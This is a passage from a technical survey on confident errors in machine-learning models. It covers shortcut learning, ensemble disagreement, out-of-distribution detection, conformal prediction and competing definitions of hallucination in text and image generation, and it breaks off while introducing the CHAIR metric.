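Pretraining on large image collections does not remove shortcuts, because those collections also contain correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) examined a version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its accuracy on pacifiers differed by 62.1 percentage points depending on whether a baby was in the picture, and it confused pacifiers with water bottles. For can openers, the presence of a can made a difference of 45.2 points. These figures measure accuracy, not confidence. The correlations arose naturally, as babies and pacifiers tend to appear together.

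There is less evidence on the newest models. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on spurious features as common across machine-learning benchmarks, and lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical data among the sources. But much of the research on remedies still uses small, older networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, tests its method on ResNet-50 and BERT, and mainly measures worst-group accuracy. Such results show that the problem persists under standard training, but they provide little evidence of how often or how confidently the largest current models make the same mistakes.

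## Do ensembles, Bayesian methods and detectors of unfamiliar inputs catch these errors?

A single network's confidence doesn't show whether another rule would have fitted the training photographs equally well. Deep ensembles and Bayesian methods address this by comparing several settings of the weights. Out-of-distribution detectors measure how unusual an input looks to a trained network. Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. Each of these methods catches some confident errors but can miss an error caused by a shortcut.

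### Several networks instead of one

A deep ensemble is the easiest of these methods to build. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train the same kind of network $M$ times, each time from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. They then average the predicted probabilities:

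$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x)$$

A deep ensemble has five networks by default. Training each network on its own random sample of the training examples made the results worse, perhaps because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Every network is therefore trained on the full dataset, which contains the same correlations for all of them. The networks can differ only because their starting weights and the order of the examples are random.

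Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed, needs only one trained network. Ordinary dropout sets random units to zero during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the network is in use. Running the same photograph through the network 100 times then gives 100 slightly different sets of probabilities to average.

Approximate Bayesian inference tries to estimate the average over all plausible weights directly. One version, the Laplace approximation, represents the posterior as a bell curve centred on the trained weights. Another, variational inference, typically gives each weight a mean and a spread and trains both, which doubles the storage. Some variants save computation and memory by treating only the last layer this way, so all their sampled functions share the same features.

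Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that the quality of a Bayesian estimate depends on the approximation and on the prior, the plausibility assigned to the weights before training. They note that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust to distribution shift. Rudner and Toner add that exact inference is infeasible for modern networks, and that approximating it loses the guarantee of an accurate uncertainty estimate.

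### Measuring disagreement

The average prediction alone doesn't show whether the members disagree. The usual measure of disagreement relies on entropy, which for a set of probabilities $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one label has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all labels are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

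$$\text{disagreement} = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Researchers usually interpret the subtracted term as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. The following example uses two classes, wolf and dog.

| Members' probabilities for "wolf" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
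| All 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Four of five 0.95, one 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| All 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

An ensemble might give the last set of predictions for a blurred photograph and the first set for a wolf on snow. If every member relies on the snow, the ensemble might also give the first set for a husky on snow. The measure then shows no epistemic uncertainty, even though all the members are wrong.

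One dissenting member in five would raise the disagreement to 0.34, so the result depends on how often at least one member dissents. Suppose each network independently has a 90% chance of learning the snow rule. All members then learn it 59% of the time in an ensemble of five and 35% of the time in an ensemble of ten. If the chance is 99%, the figures are 95% and 90%, so doubling the ensemble hardly helps.

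Simplicity bias suggests that the chance can be close to 1. In the artificial datasets of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, networks relied only on the simplest feature even when 249 complex ones also predicted the label. They could have learned the complex features, since networks trained without the simple feature did so and reached 100% accuracy.

Morwani and colleagues propose making the networks in an ensemble differ by training each new one on features that the earlier ones did not use. Their ensembles were significantly more robust to random noise. This is encouraging, but robustness to noise does not establish robustness to cues that point to the wrong label.

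### Disagreement about coloured digits

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested how shortcuts affect disagreement. They sorted the handwritten digits of MNIST into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. In one version, they coloured whole images red, green or blue according to class. In another, they added a single coloured pixel in the top left corner. The colour appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the 10,000 training images and always matched the class. The remaining images stayed black and white, so 500 images had no colour cue in the 95% setting.

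In one experiment, ensembles of three small convolutional networks classified black-and-white zeros, a digit that none of the networks had been trained on. When 95% or 100% of the training images had whole-image colour, each network was almost fully confident, often in a different class from the others. Disagreement was therefore close to its maximum, while the average entropy of their individual predictions was close to zero. The effect was weaker at 95% than at 100%.

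The single pixel produced a similar but weaker pattern. When it was in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training, and when it was in only half, the results resembled those without a cue. Ensembles trained without colour gave a wide spread of values, and their members disagreed completely only on a few zeros. These comparisons cover the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, averaged over three runs. With five members instead of three, whole-image colour still produced strong disagreement, but the pixel produced less.

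Wimmer and colleagues also measured accuracy on black-and-white digits from 1 to 9. Without a colour cue in training it was 97%.

| Training images with the cue | Accuracy, whole image coloured | Accuracy, one coloured pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

Random guessing would score about 33%, so networks that always had whole-image colour in training had learned little about the shapes. That probably explains why they disagreed about the zeros, because training had determined how each network responded to red, green and blue but left its response to black and white largely to chance.

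The experiment therefore shows what happens when a cue is missing, but not when it is misleading. A red 5 would have a misleading cue, like the husky on snow. Networks that had learned that red means 1 to 3 would probably all put it in that class with high confidence and so barely disagree. Wimmer and colleagues did not run this test, though they acknowledge that all members of an ensemble may learn the same shortcut and therefore agree.

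Their results also make it harder to interpret disagreement as ignorance. If we know nothing about a coin, we could treat every degree of bias as equally plausible. We could instead be sure that it always lands the same way without knowing which. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but the disagreement measure is 0.19 nats in the first and 0.69, its maximum, in the second, because it is largest when every hypothesis predicts an outcome with certainty and those predictions conflict.

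Wimmer and colleagues suggest that shortcuts produce the second kind of uncertainty. None of their ensembles had been trained on zeros. The ones trained with strong colour cues showed this much more clearly than the one trained without colour, which was far better at recognizing digits. So high disagreement is good evidence that something is wrong, but low disagreement is weak evidence that the network has learned enough. Comparing the disagreement values of two ensembles can also mislead.

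### How the methods did under distribution shift

The standard early comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They tested ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and temperature scaling on images, text and advertising data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted versions of each dataset. Higher ECE means worse calibration.

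| Method | CIFAR-10: median / 75th percentile | ImageNet: median / 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

Ensembles had the clearest advantage on the more difficult versions. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain this advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit. Variational inference did best on MNIST, but the researchers had trouble getting it to work on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

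Calibration still got worse under every method as the shift increased. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Ensembles did best again, but fewer than 65% of their answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

This comparison is seven years old and used small ResNets for the images. More importantly for shortcuts, its distortions make pictures harder to read but don't reverse a correlation. Blurring a photograph of a wolf on snow weakens the evidence for "wolf", and five networks may well react to the blur differently. Replacing the wolf with a husky leaves the snow just as clear, so networks that rely on the snow could all still predict "wolf".

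### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and flags those on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that correctly classified examples tend to get higher confidence than errors and unfamiliar inputs. Confidence can therefore help rank inputs even when its value is misleading.

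Other detectors use the network's internal features $e(x)$, usually taken from just before the last layer. The Mahalanobis score is minus the distance from these features to the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within the classes. With a single feature, the distance is the square of the number of standard deviations from the class average, so an input three standard deviations away has a distance of 9 and a score of −9.

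Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts, called the miss rate. Current detectors still do poorly on difficult cases by this measure. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collected out-of-distribution images from ImageNet's validation set, and every detector it tested accepted most of them when used with ordinary classifiers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that many worked well on models with standard training but worse on models trained with other methods.

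### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't solve the problem. A detector is meant to identify inputs from a different distribution than the training data, but confidence scores measure the network's uncertainty about which familiar label to choose, and feature scores measure whether the input produces unusual features. A detector using either kind of score can therefore be wrong about where an input came from.

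In their simplest example, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the model's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet images from similar-looking images of other classes. Where useful features did exist, the Mahalanobis score mixed them with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the best features raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average,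 but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse on other sets.

Confidence scores did not reliably separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs containing several objects got low confidence because more than one label was right, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got about as much confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models, scores based on logits missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

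Li and colleagues also examined the common remedies:

- Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on a collection of outside images. It improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%.
- An extra class for unfamiliar inputs works when the training outliers resemble the later ones. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, flagged bottles and cans but often missed hamsters and mice.
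- Larger models help slowly. Even with the features of the largest model they tested, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples had an AUROC below 0.95 on similar-looking images. Li and colleagues treat that shortfall of more than 5 percentage points as error that no detector could remove.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on how probable an input is under the unfamiliar distribution compared with the familiar one. Models that estimate the probability $p(x)$ of the input itself supply only the familiar half of that comparison, so a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the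 same probability, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives lower probability to inputs further to the right, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

They make a similar objection to ensembles and Bayesian methods. As training data accumulate, the posterior narrows until epistemic uncertainty almost vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their test with a Bayesian last layer, more training data made detection worse. But the argument applies only to functions that the data can distinguish, and the wolf photographs can't distinguish the ground rule from the animal rule. An exact posterior that gave weight to both rules would stay uncertain about the husky, however many of these photographs there were. Ordinary ensembles can lose this uncertainty because all their members may learn the same rule.

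Some of the poor results behind this criticism come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and contamination can't explain the overlap between cats and dogs.

A better reply is that users mostly care whether the classifier's answer is right, not which distribution the input came from. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) had already criticized researchers for justifying detectors as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, then testing them on detecting distribution shift instead. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) goes further and defines "out-of-distribution" by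 whether the model's predictions on the input are reliable.

This reply applies to some of Li and colleagues' examples. Flagging a photograph of several objects is reasonable if the classifier may choose the wrong one. They also count it as a failure when a language model trained on MultiNLI accepts examples from SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs. But both datasets use the same three labels, so many of the accepted answers may be correct. The reply doesn't apply when a classifier confidently labels a dog "cat", which is a failure under either definition.

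### Unfamiliar inputs and misleading cues

An unfamiliar input and a misleading cue are different problems. A photograph of a boat is unfamiliar to a bird classifier, and a detector should flag it because no available label is right. But a waterbird on land has a correct label, and both the bird and the background resemble the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a perfect detector would reject some unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets right and accept some familiar ones that it gets wrong. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also treats detecting novelty and predicting errors as separate tasks.

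Spurious correlations also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. For *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained ResNet-18s on versions of Waterbirds where the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They tested the networks on landscapes without birds and on unrelated images such as house numbers. The energy score is another measure computed from the logits, and the Gram score is another computed from internal features. These are the miss rates for the networks trained at 70%.

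| Detector | Landscapes without birds | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| Energy score | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis score | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Gram score | 58.3% | 0.7% |

Feature-based detectors caught nearly all the unrelated images but missed most of the landscapes, which shared a background with the training data. The networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, although these scenes contained no birds.

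The energy score missed 59.9% of landscapes when the background matched the bird in 50% of training images, and 74.4% when it matched in 90%. Results varied by about 12 percentage points between runs, so this increase is only suggestive. The miss rate on unrelated images rose more, from about 19% to 51%. The correlation can't be the only cause of the misses, since the detector missed most landscapes even at a 50% match, when the background carried no information about the bird.

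The husky on snow should be harder to flag than these landscapes, because both the background and the animal's class are familiar. If 5% of the dogs in the training set stood on snow, the photograph isn't out of distribution, and a perfect detector would not flag it. If none did, the combination is new, but a detector can flag it only if the network's features contain information about the animal as well as the ground, as they often do in networks trained on Waterbirds.

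### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to identify suspicious inputs. It returns a set of labels, and the size of the set expresses the uncertainty. In a common version, researchers hold out $n$ labelled examples and give each a score, $s_i = 1 - p(\text{correct label})$. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off $q$, the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest. For a new input $x$, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off:

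$$C(x) = \{k : 1 - p_k(x) \le q\}$$

If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, then

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated. But Rudner and Toner stress that the guarantee holds only if there is no distribution shift, that users often can't tell when this assumption fails, and that it would fail in all the example applications where they most want better uncertainty estimates.

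The guarantee can hold even for the classifier that uses only the background. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that goes with the background, and that the background matches the animal in 950 of 1,000 held-out photographs. The correct label then has a score of 0.05 in those 950 photographs and 0.95 in the other 50. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 901st smallest score, which is 0.05. Every photograph on snow therefore gets the set {wolf}, and the sets contain the correct label 95% of the time, above the guaranteed 90%.

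The same sets contain the right answer only 50% of the time at a place where the background matches the animal in half the photographs. Even without any shift, they never contain the right answer for dogs on snow, because the guarantee is an average over all photographs. Raising the guarantee to 99% would raise the cut-off to 0.95, and every set would contain both labels. Someone who already suspected that the classifier relied on snow could choose a separate cut-off for each combination of animal and background. This would extend the guarantee to dogs on snow, but with this classifier every set would again be {wolf, dog}.

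## How do Ji et al. (2023) define and explain hallucination?

A wolf classifier can only be wrong by picking the wrong label from its list, but a system that generates text or images can also add details it was not given, such as a date, a person or a star. Researchers call many of these additions hallucinations. The word first described a useful technique, and its meaning has kept changing since.

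### From useful detail to error

In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) wanted to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance images. In one test, they enlarged pictures from 24 by 32 pixels to 96 by 128. Each input pixel is roughly the average of 16 output pixels, and many sets of 16 numbers have the same average, so the small picture can't determine the large one.

Their algorithm took the missing detail from photographs of other faces. For each spot in the picture, it found the training face that looked most similar there at low resolution and copied the brightness changes from its sharp version. It then solved for the image that best fitted both the copied changes and the input. Baker and Kanade wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", and meant this favourably. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they named this kind of algorithm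 "hallucination" and also applied it to printed text.

With about 5,000 training samples, the algorithm hardly ever did worse on faces than a standard interpolation method. It did worse than interpolation on a set of miscellaneous images, mostly outdoor scenes, because what it had learned about faces was harmful there, much as a shortcut is harmful after a distribution shift. Baker and Kanade also pointed out that the enlarged picture contains no new information, but they expected it to make people much more confident about whether they had seen the person before. They did not test this, and it concerns the viewer's confidence, not the model's.

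According to Ji and colleagues, "hallucination" kept its positive sense in computer vision, where it meant filling in missing parts of images and generating new ones. Researchers in image captioning and object detection then began using it for a model's error of reporting an object that isn't there, and research on text generation adopted a similar meaning. Ji and colleagues justify borrowing the term from psychology by saying that a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and that hallucinated text likewise reads as fluent and well grounded.

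Image reconstruction now has its own error sense too. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, studied networks that sharpen blurred astronomical images or enlarge photographs, and that sometimes add plausible structures the true image lacks. Their metric uses a form of conformal prediction. They convert the image into coefficients that each describe the texture at a particular place and scale. Around each predicted coefficient $\hat y_j$ they put an interval of radius $R_j$, calibrated on held-out images so that it contains the true value $y_j$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The hallucination score of a coefficient is the distance by which the truth lies outside the interval:

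$$\max\{|\hat y_j - y_j| - R_j,\ 0\}$$

If the network predicts 0.9 with a radius of 0.25, a true value of 0.7 gives a score of zero and a true value of 0.5 gives 0.15. The overall metric caps these scores and averages them. In their experiments, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues found that there was a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination and that models with similar accuracy could have different hallucination levels.

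This definition is close to that of overconfidence, because it counts only errors larger than the stated uncertainty. But the intervals are allowed to miss a share $\alpha$ of the true values, so a positive score doesn't by itself show miscalibration. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the error, so a missing star can count as much as an invented one.

### Unfaithful is not the same as false

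Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In summarization, the source is the article being summarized. In data-to-text generation, where a model describes structured data in words, the source is often a table. In dialogue, it is the earlier conversation, a supplied set of facts, or both.

Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. In the survey's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives the year as 2021. Extrinsic hallucinations can't be confirmed or contradicted from the source. The same article reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. A second summary states that China has started clinical trials, which the article doesn't mention.

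Faithfulness means agreement with the source, and factuality means agreement with the world. Some researchers treat the source as the standard for facts, which makes the two identical, but Ji and colleagues follow Maynez et al. in separating them. The distinction matters because a source can be wrong. The article in the example dates "the initial outbreak" of Ebola to 2014, although the first known outbreaks were in 1976.

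| Statement in a summary | Compared with the article | True? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019 | Agrees | Yes | Not a hallucination |
| The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2021 | Contradicts | No | Intrinsic |
| The initial outbreak was in 2014 | Agrees | No | Not a hallucination |
| The initial outbreak was in 1976 | Contradicts | Yes | Intrinsic |
| Merck makes the Ebola vaccine | Not mentioned | Yes | Extrinsic |

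So whether a statement is a hallucination depends on whether the source supports it, not on whether it is true. Ji and colleagues note that true extrinsic additions can make a summary more informative, though most researchers treat them with caution because they can't verify them against the source. Ji and colleagues even count somebody's real email address as a hallucination when a language model reproduces it from its training data, because the address is not in the source.

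The definition also varies between tasks. In machine translation, most researchers use "hallucination" only for output unrelated to the source text. In one example, a system translated a German sentence about the need for stricter controls as a claim that blood alone moves the wheel of history. In question answering, the source is often world knowledge, so faithfulness and factuality mean nearly the same thing.

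These errors were common in the systems the survey covers. Falke et al. found hallucinated content in 25% of the summaries from three leading systems. A summary full of hallucinations could still score well on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

### What causes it

The first cause is in the training data. The WIKIBIO dataset pairs the first sentence of each Wikipedia biography with the article's infobox, the table of facts beside the text. A model learns to write the sentence from the table, but Dhingra et al. found that 62% of the sentences contain information that the table lacks. The cross-entropy loss treats every word of the sentence as correct, so it rewards the model for guessing what the table leaves out.

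Suppose the tables for a group of footballers never give a nationality, but 70% of the sentences paired with those tables describe the player as English. The loss is lowest when the model assigns "English" a probability of 0.7. A program that always picks the most probable word then describes every footballer in the group as English. These statements are all extrinsic hallucinations, and 30% of them are false. However, the model is not overconfident, because its confidence equals its accuracy.

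Other features of the data can have similar effects. Repeated passages make a model more likely to reproduce memorized phrases. Datasets of casual conversation contain many replies that bring in facts from outside the conversation, and models trained on them do the same. But cleaning the data does not prevent all hallucinations. Parikh et al. found that they occur even when the reference texts hardly diverge from their sources.

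Many of the systems in the survey have an encoder, which turns the source into internal features, and a decoder, which uses those features to write the output one token at a time. Ji et al. write that if the encoder learns wrong correlations between parts of the training data, the output could diverge from the input. They cite four papers for this but describe no experiment there. Elsewhere they suggest that a model trained on a single dataset may fail to learn the actual features of the task, which resembles learning a shortcut. For example, a model that writes basketball reports from score tables might learn that the home team usually wins and report a home win when the table shows a defeat.

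Even if the encoder has encoded the source correctly, the decoder may draw on the wrong part of it and mix up two similar entities. One of the survey's dialogue examples shows a similar confusion, with a system giving "Roger Nadal" as its favourite tennis player.

Hallucination can also come from the way a program picks tokens. In top-$k$ sampling, it draws at random from the $k$ most probable tokens, which makes the text more varied. Dziri et al. found that such decoding methods were associated with more hallucination, and Ji et al. conjecture that the added randomness is the cause. If a model gives the correct year a probability of 0.6 and two wrong years 0.25 and 0.15, always taking the top token gives the right year, but sampling from all three gives a wrong one 40% of the time. This kind of error doesn't require overconfidence either, because the model gave each wrong year a low probability.

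Exposure bias arises because the decoder learns to predict each token from the correct preceding words, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens would contain at least one error 63% of the time. Exposure bias can make this worse, because a sentence that already contains a mistake may be unlike anything the decoder continued in training. The model's own output then creates a distribution shift, and the risk of this grows with the length of the text.

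Finally, Longpre et al. found that pretrained models can rely more on knowledge stored in their weights than on the input. If an article reports that a company has replaced its chief executive, the summary might name the old one. The stored association closely resembles a spurious correlation, because it was right in most of the training text but is wrong for this article. Ji et al. list this problem separately from the encoder's wrong correlations, but don't discuss the resemblance.

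### Does the survey support the claim about overconfidence?

Ji et al. name learned correlations as a cause of hallucination, and the clearest case is in their section on vision and language. Biten et al. hypothesized that captioning models mention absent objects mainly because certain objects regularly appear together in the training images. They altered the training data to make these pairings more even, and the models hallucinated fewer objects without any change to their architecture. This is better evidence that correlations cause hallucination than the sentence about encoders, though it comes from one group's work on one task.

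Uncertainty appears in the survey mainly as a warning sign for hallucination and as something to reduce. In the section on data-to-text generation, Ji and colleagues describe a method by Xiao and Wang that starts from the observation that hallucination becomes more probable as predictive uncertainty rises. The method modifies beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial sentences and extends them in parallel. In simplified form, each candidate gets the score

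$$\log P - \lambda U$$

where $P$ is its probability, $U$ is the model's uncertainty about the chosen words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The vision-language section returns to this method and reports that reducing uncertainty can lead to less hallucination. A list of modified architectures also includes an "uncertainty-aware decoder". Ji and colleagues never describe hallucination as overconfidence, and they don't compare any model's confidence with its accuracy.

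A link between hallucination and high uncertainty is compatible with overconfidence, though it seems to count against the claim. The classifier used earlier to illustrate expected calibration error (ECE) was wrong 20% of the time at confidence 0.95 and 40% of the time at confidence 0.60, so it made errors more often when it was less certain. Yet it was overconfident only at 0.95, and a penalty on uncertain answers would not reduce the errors it made there.

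The survey can therefore be cited for the claim that wrong correlations can lead to unfaithful text, but not for the claim that models are too sure of that text. The measurements by Jones et al. on Waterbirds and CelebA, for example, are much better evidence that correlations produce confident errors, although they concern classifiers, not text generators.

### Chatbots without a source text

A chatbot often receives only a question, with no source text for its answer to contradict. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. They also describe Huang et al.'s division of hallucinations into two types, which many researchers now use. Factuality hallucinations either conflict with known facts, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, or invent something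 that no evidence supports, such as a Sarah Collins who travelled to Mars in 2022. Faithfulness hallucinations disregard the user's instructions, contradict the supplied text, or break the rules of logic. The term has become so broad that this last group includes answering 50 to "5 + 5 × 5".

Alansari and Luqman give confident errors more prominence in their newer survey. They warn that detectors based on uncertainty often miss a hallucination when the model is highly confident in a wrong answer. Language models give such answers partly for statistical reasons and because of how developers score the models.

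Ji, Bang and Fung, who co-wrote the original survey, have since helped write a different definition. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but treat the training data as a second source. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one with the training data. They keep factuality separate from both.

In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers Tokyo. This answer is false after the 2024 Games in Paris, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Huang et al.'s division would apparently count it as one, since it contradicts a known fact. In another example, a user supplies a document that wrongly places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where they were held according to the document. The answer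 "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues argue that hallucination and poor factuality need different remedies. A model hallucinates less if it declines to answer when unsure, but this doesn't add to the facts it knows. Giving it up-to-date documents can improve its factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same distinction in its experiments.

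This definition is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues work around this by asking about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most models have seen, and about invented things, which no model can have seen. Their definition also leaves unclear whether a spurious correlation in the training data counts as support. If a model infers a stranger's nationality from a surname, no training document supports the statement about that person, but the training data do support the general pattern.

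In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect answer, which would exclude a reply such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912". They examined 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

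They then sort hallucinations into two types by rewording the question and varying the instructions and sampling settings. If any version gets the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people readily answer "two" although they know it was Noah. If every version gets a wrong answer stated without doubt, the error is a confabulation. The label depends on how many versions the researchers try, since another might still get the right answer.

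Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty, so they judge confidence by wording rather than by predicted probability. Even under this strict definition, then, a hallucination isn't necessarily an overconfident prediction as calibration research uses the term.

### Is "hallucination" the right word?

The main objection to the word "hallucination" is that it suggests a model perceives things. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) discusses this objection and the proposal to use "confabulation" instead, a medical term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. The paper answers the objection by treating "hallucination" as a metaphor for a property of the output, not a description of a cognitive process. This fits Ji and colleagues' definition, which depends on how the output compares with a source and not on whether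 the model perceives anything.

"Confabulation" is also a psychiatric term that likens models to people, as *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general word because clinical confabulation comes from missing or inaccessible knowledge, whereas many wrong answers disappear when someone rephrases the question. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) proposes "fact fabrication", which avoids the psychiatric comparison but fits poorly when a summary contradicts its source with a true statement.

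Besides objecting to the metaphor, *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) argues that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so calling some of them hallucinations is a judgement people make afterwards. This description of the process is correct, but the category can still be useful. The wolf classifier also computes its right and wrong labels in the same way, and researchers can still count its mistakes by comparing the labels with the animals.

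## Why do image-describing models report objects that are not there?

Image-captioning models sometimes mention an object that isn't in the photograph, such as a sink in a kitchen that has none. Researchers call this object hallucination. It happens partly because the model combines what is visible with what usually appears in such a scene. The model predicts each word from the image and the words so far, and both can make "sink" a more likely next word. The phrase "a kitchen with a stove and a" often precedes "sink", and the stoves and worktops visible in the image usually appear near sinks.

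Bayes' rule shows how an expectation can outweigh visual evidence. Suppose 90% of the kitchens in the training photographs have a sink, so the odds of a sink are 9 to 1. In one photograph the worktop is partly in shadow, and this view is four times as common in kitchens without a sink as in kitchens with one. The odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{sink} \mid \text{view})}{P(\text{no sink} \mid \text{view})} = 9 \times \frac{1}{4} = 2.25$$

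This gives a probability of 0.69 that the photograph contains a sink, even though the visual evidence suggests that it doesn't. In a kind of room where only 5% of photographs contain a sink, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.013.

Cross-entropy loss pushes a network's probabilities towards the result of this calculation, although the network doesn't explicitly perform it. The result is right for kitchens like those in the training data. If only half the kitchens where people use the model have a sink, the right probability is 0.20, and 0.69 is badly overconfident.

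### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the standard measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). One version counts objects and the other counts sentences:

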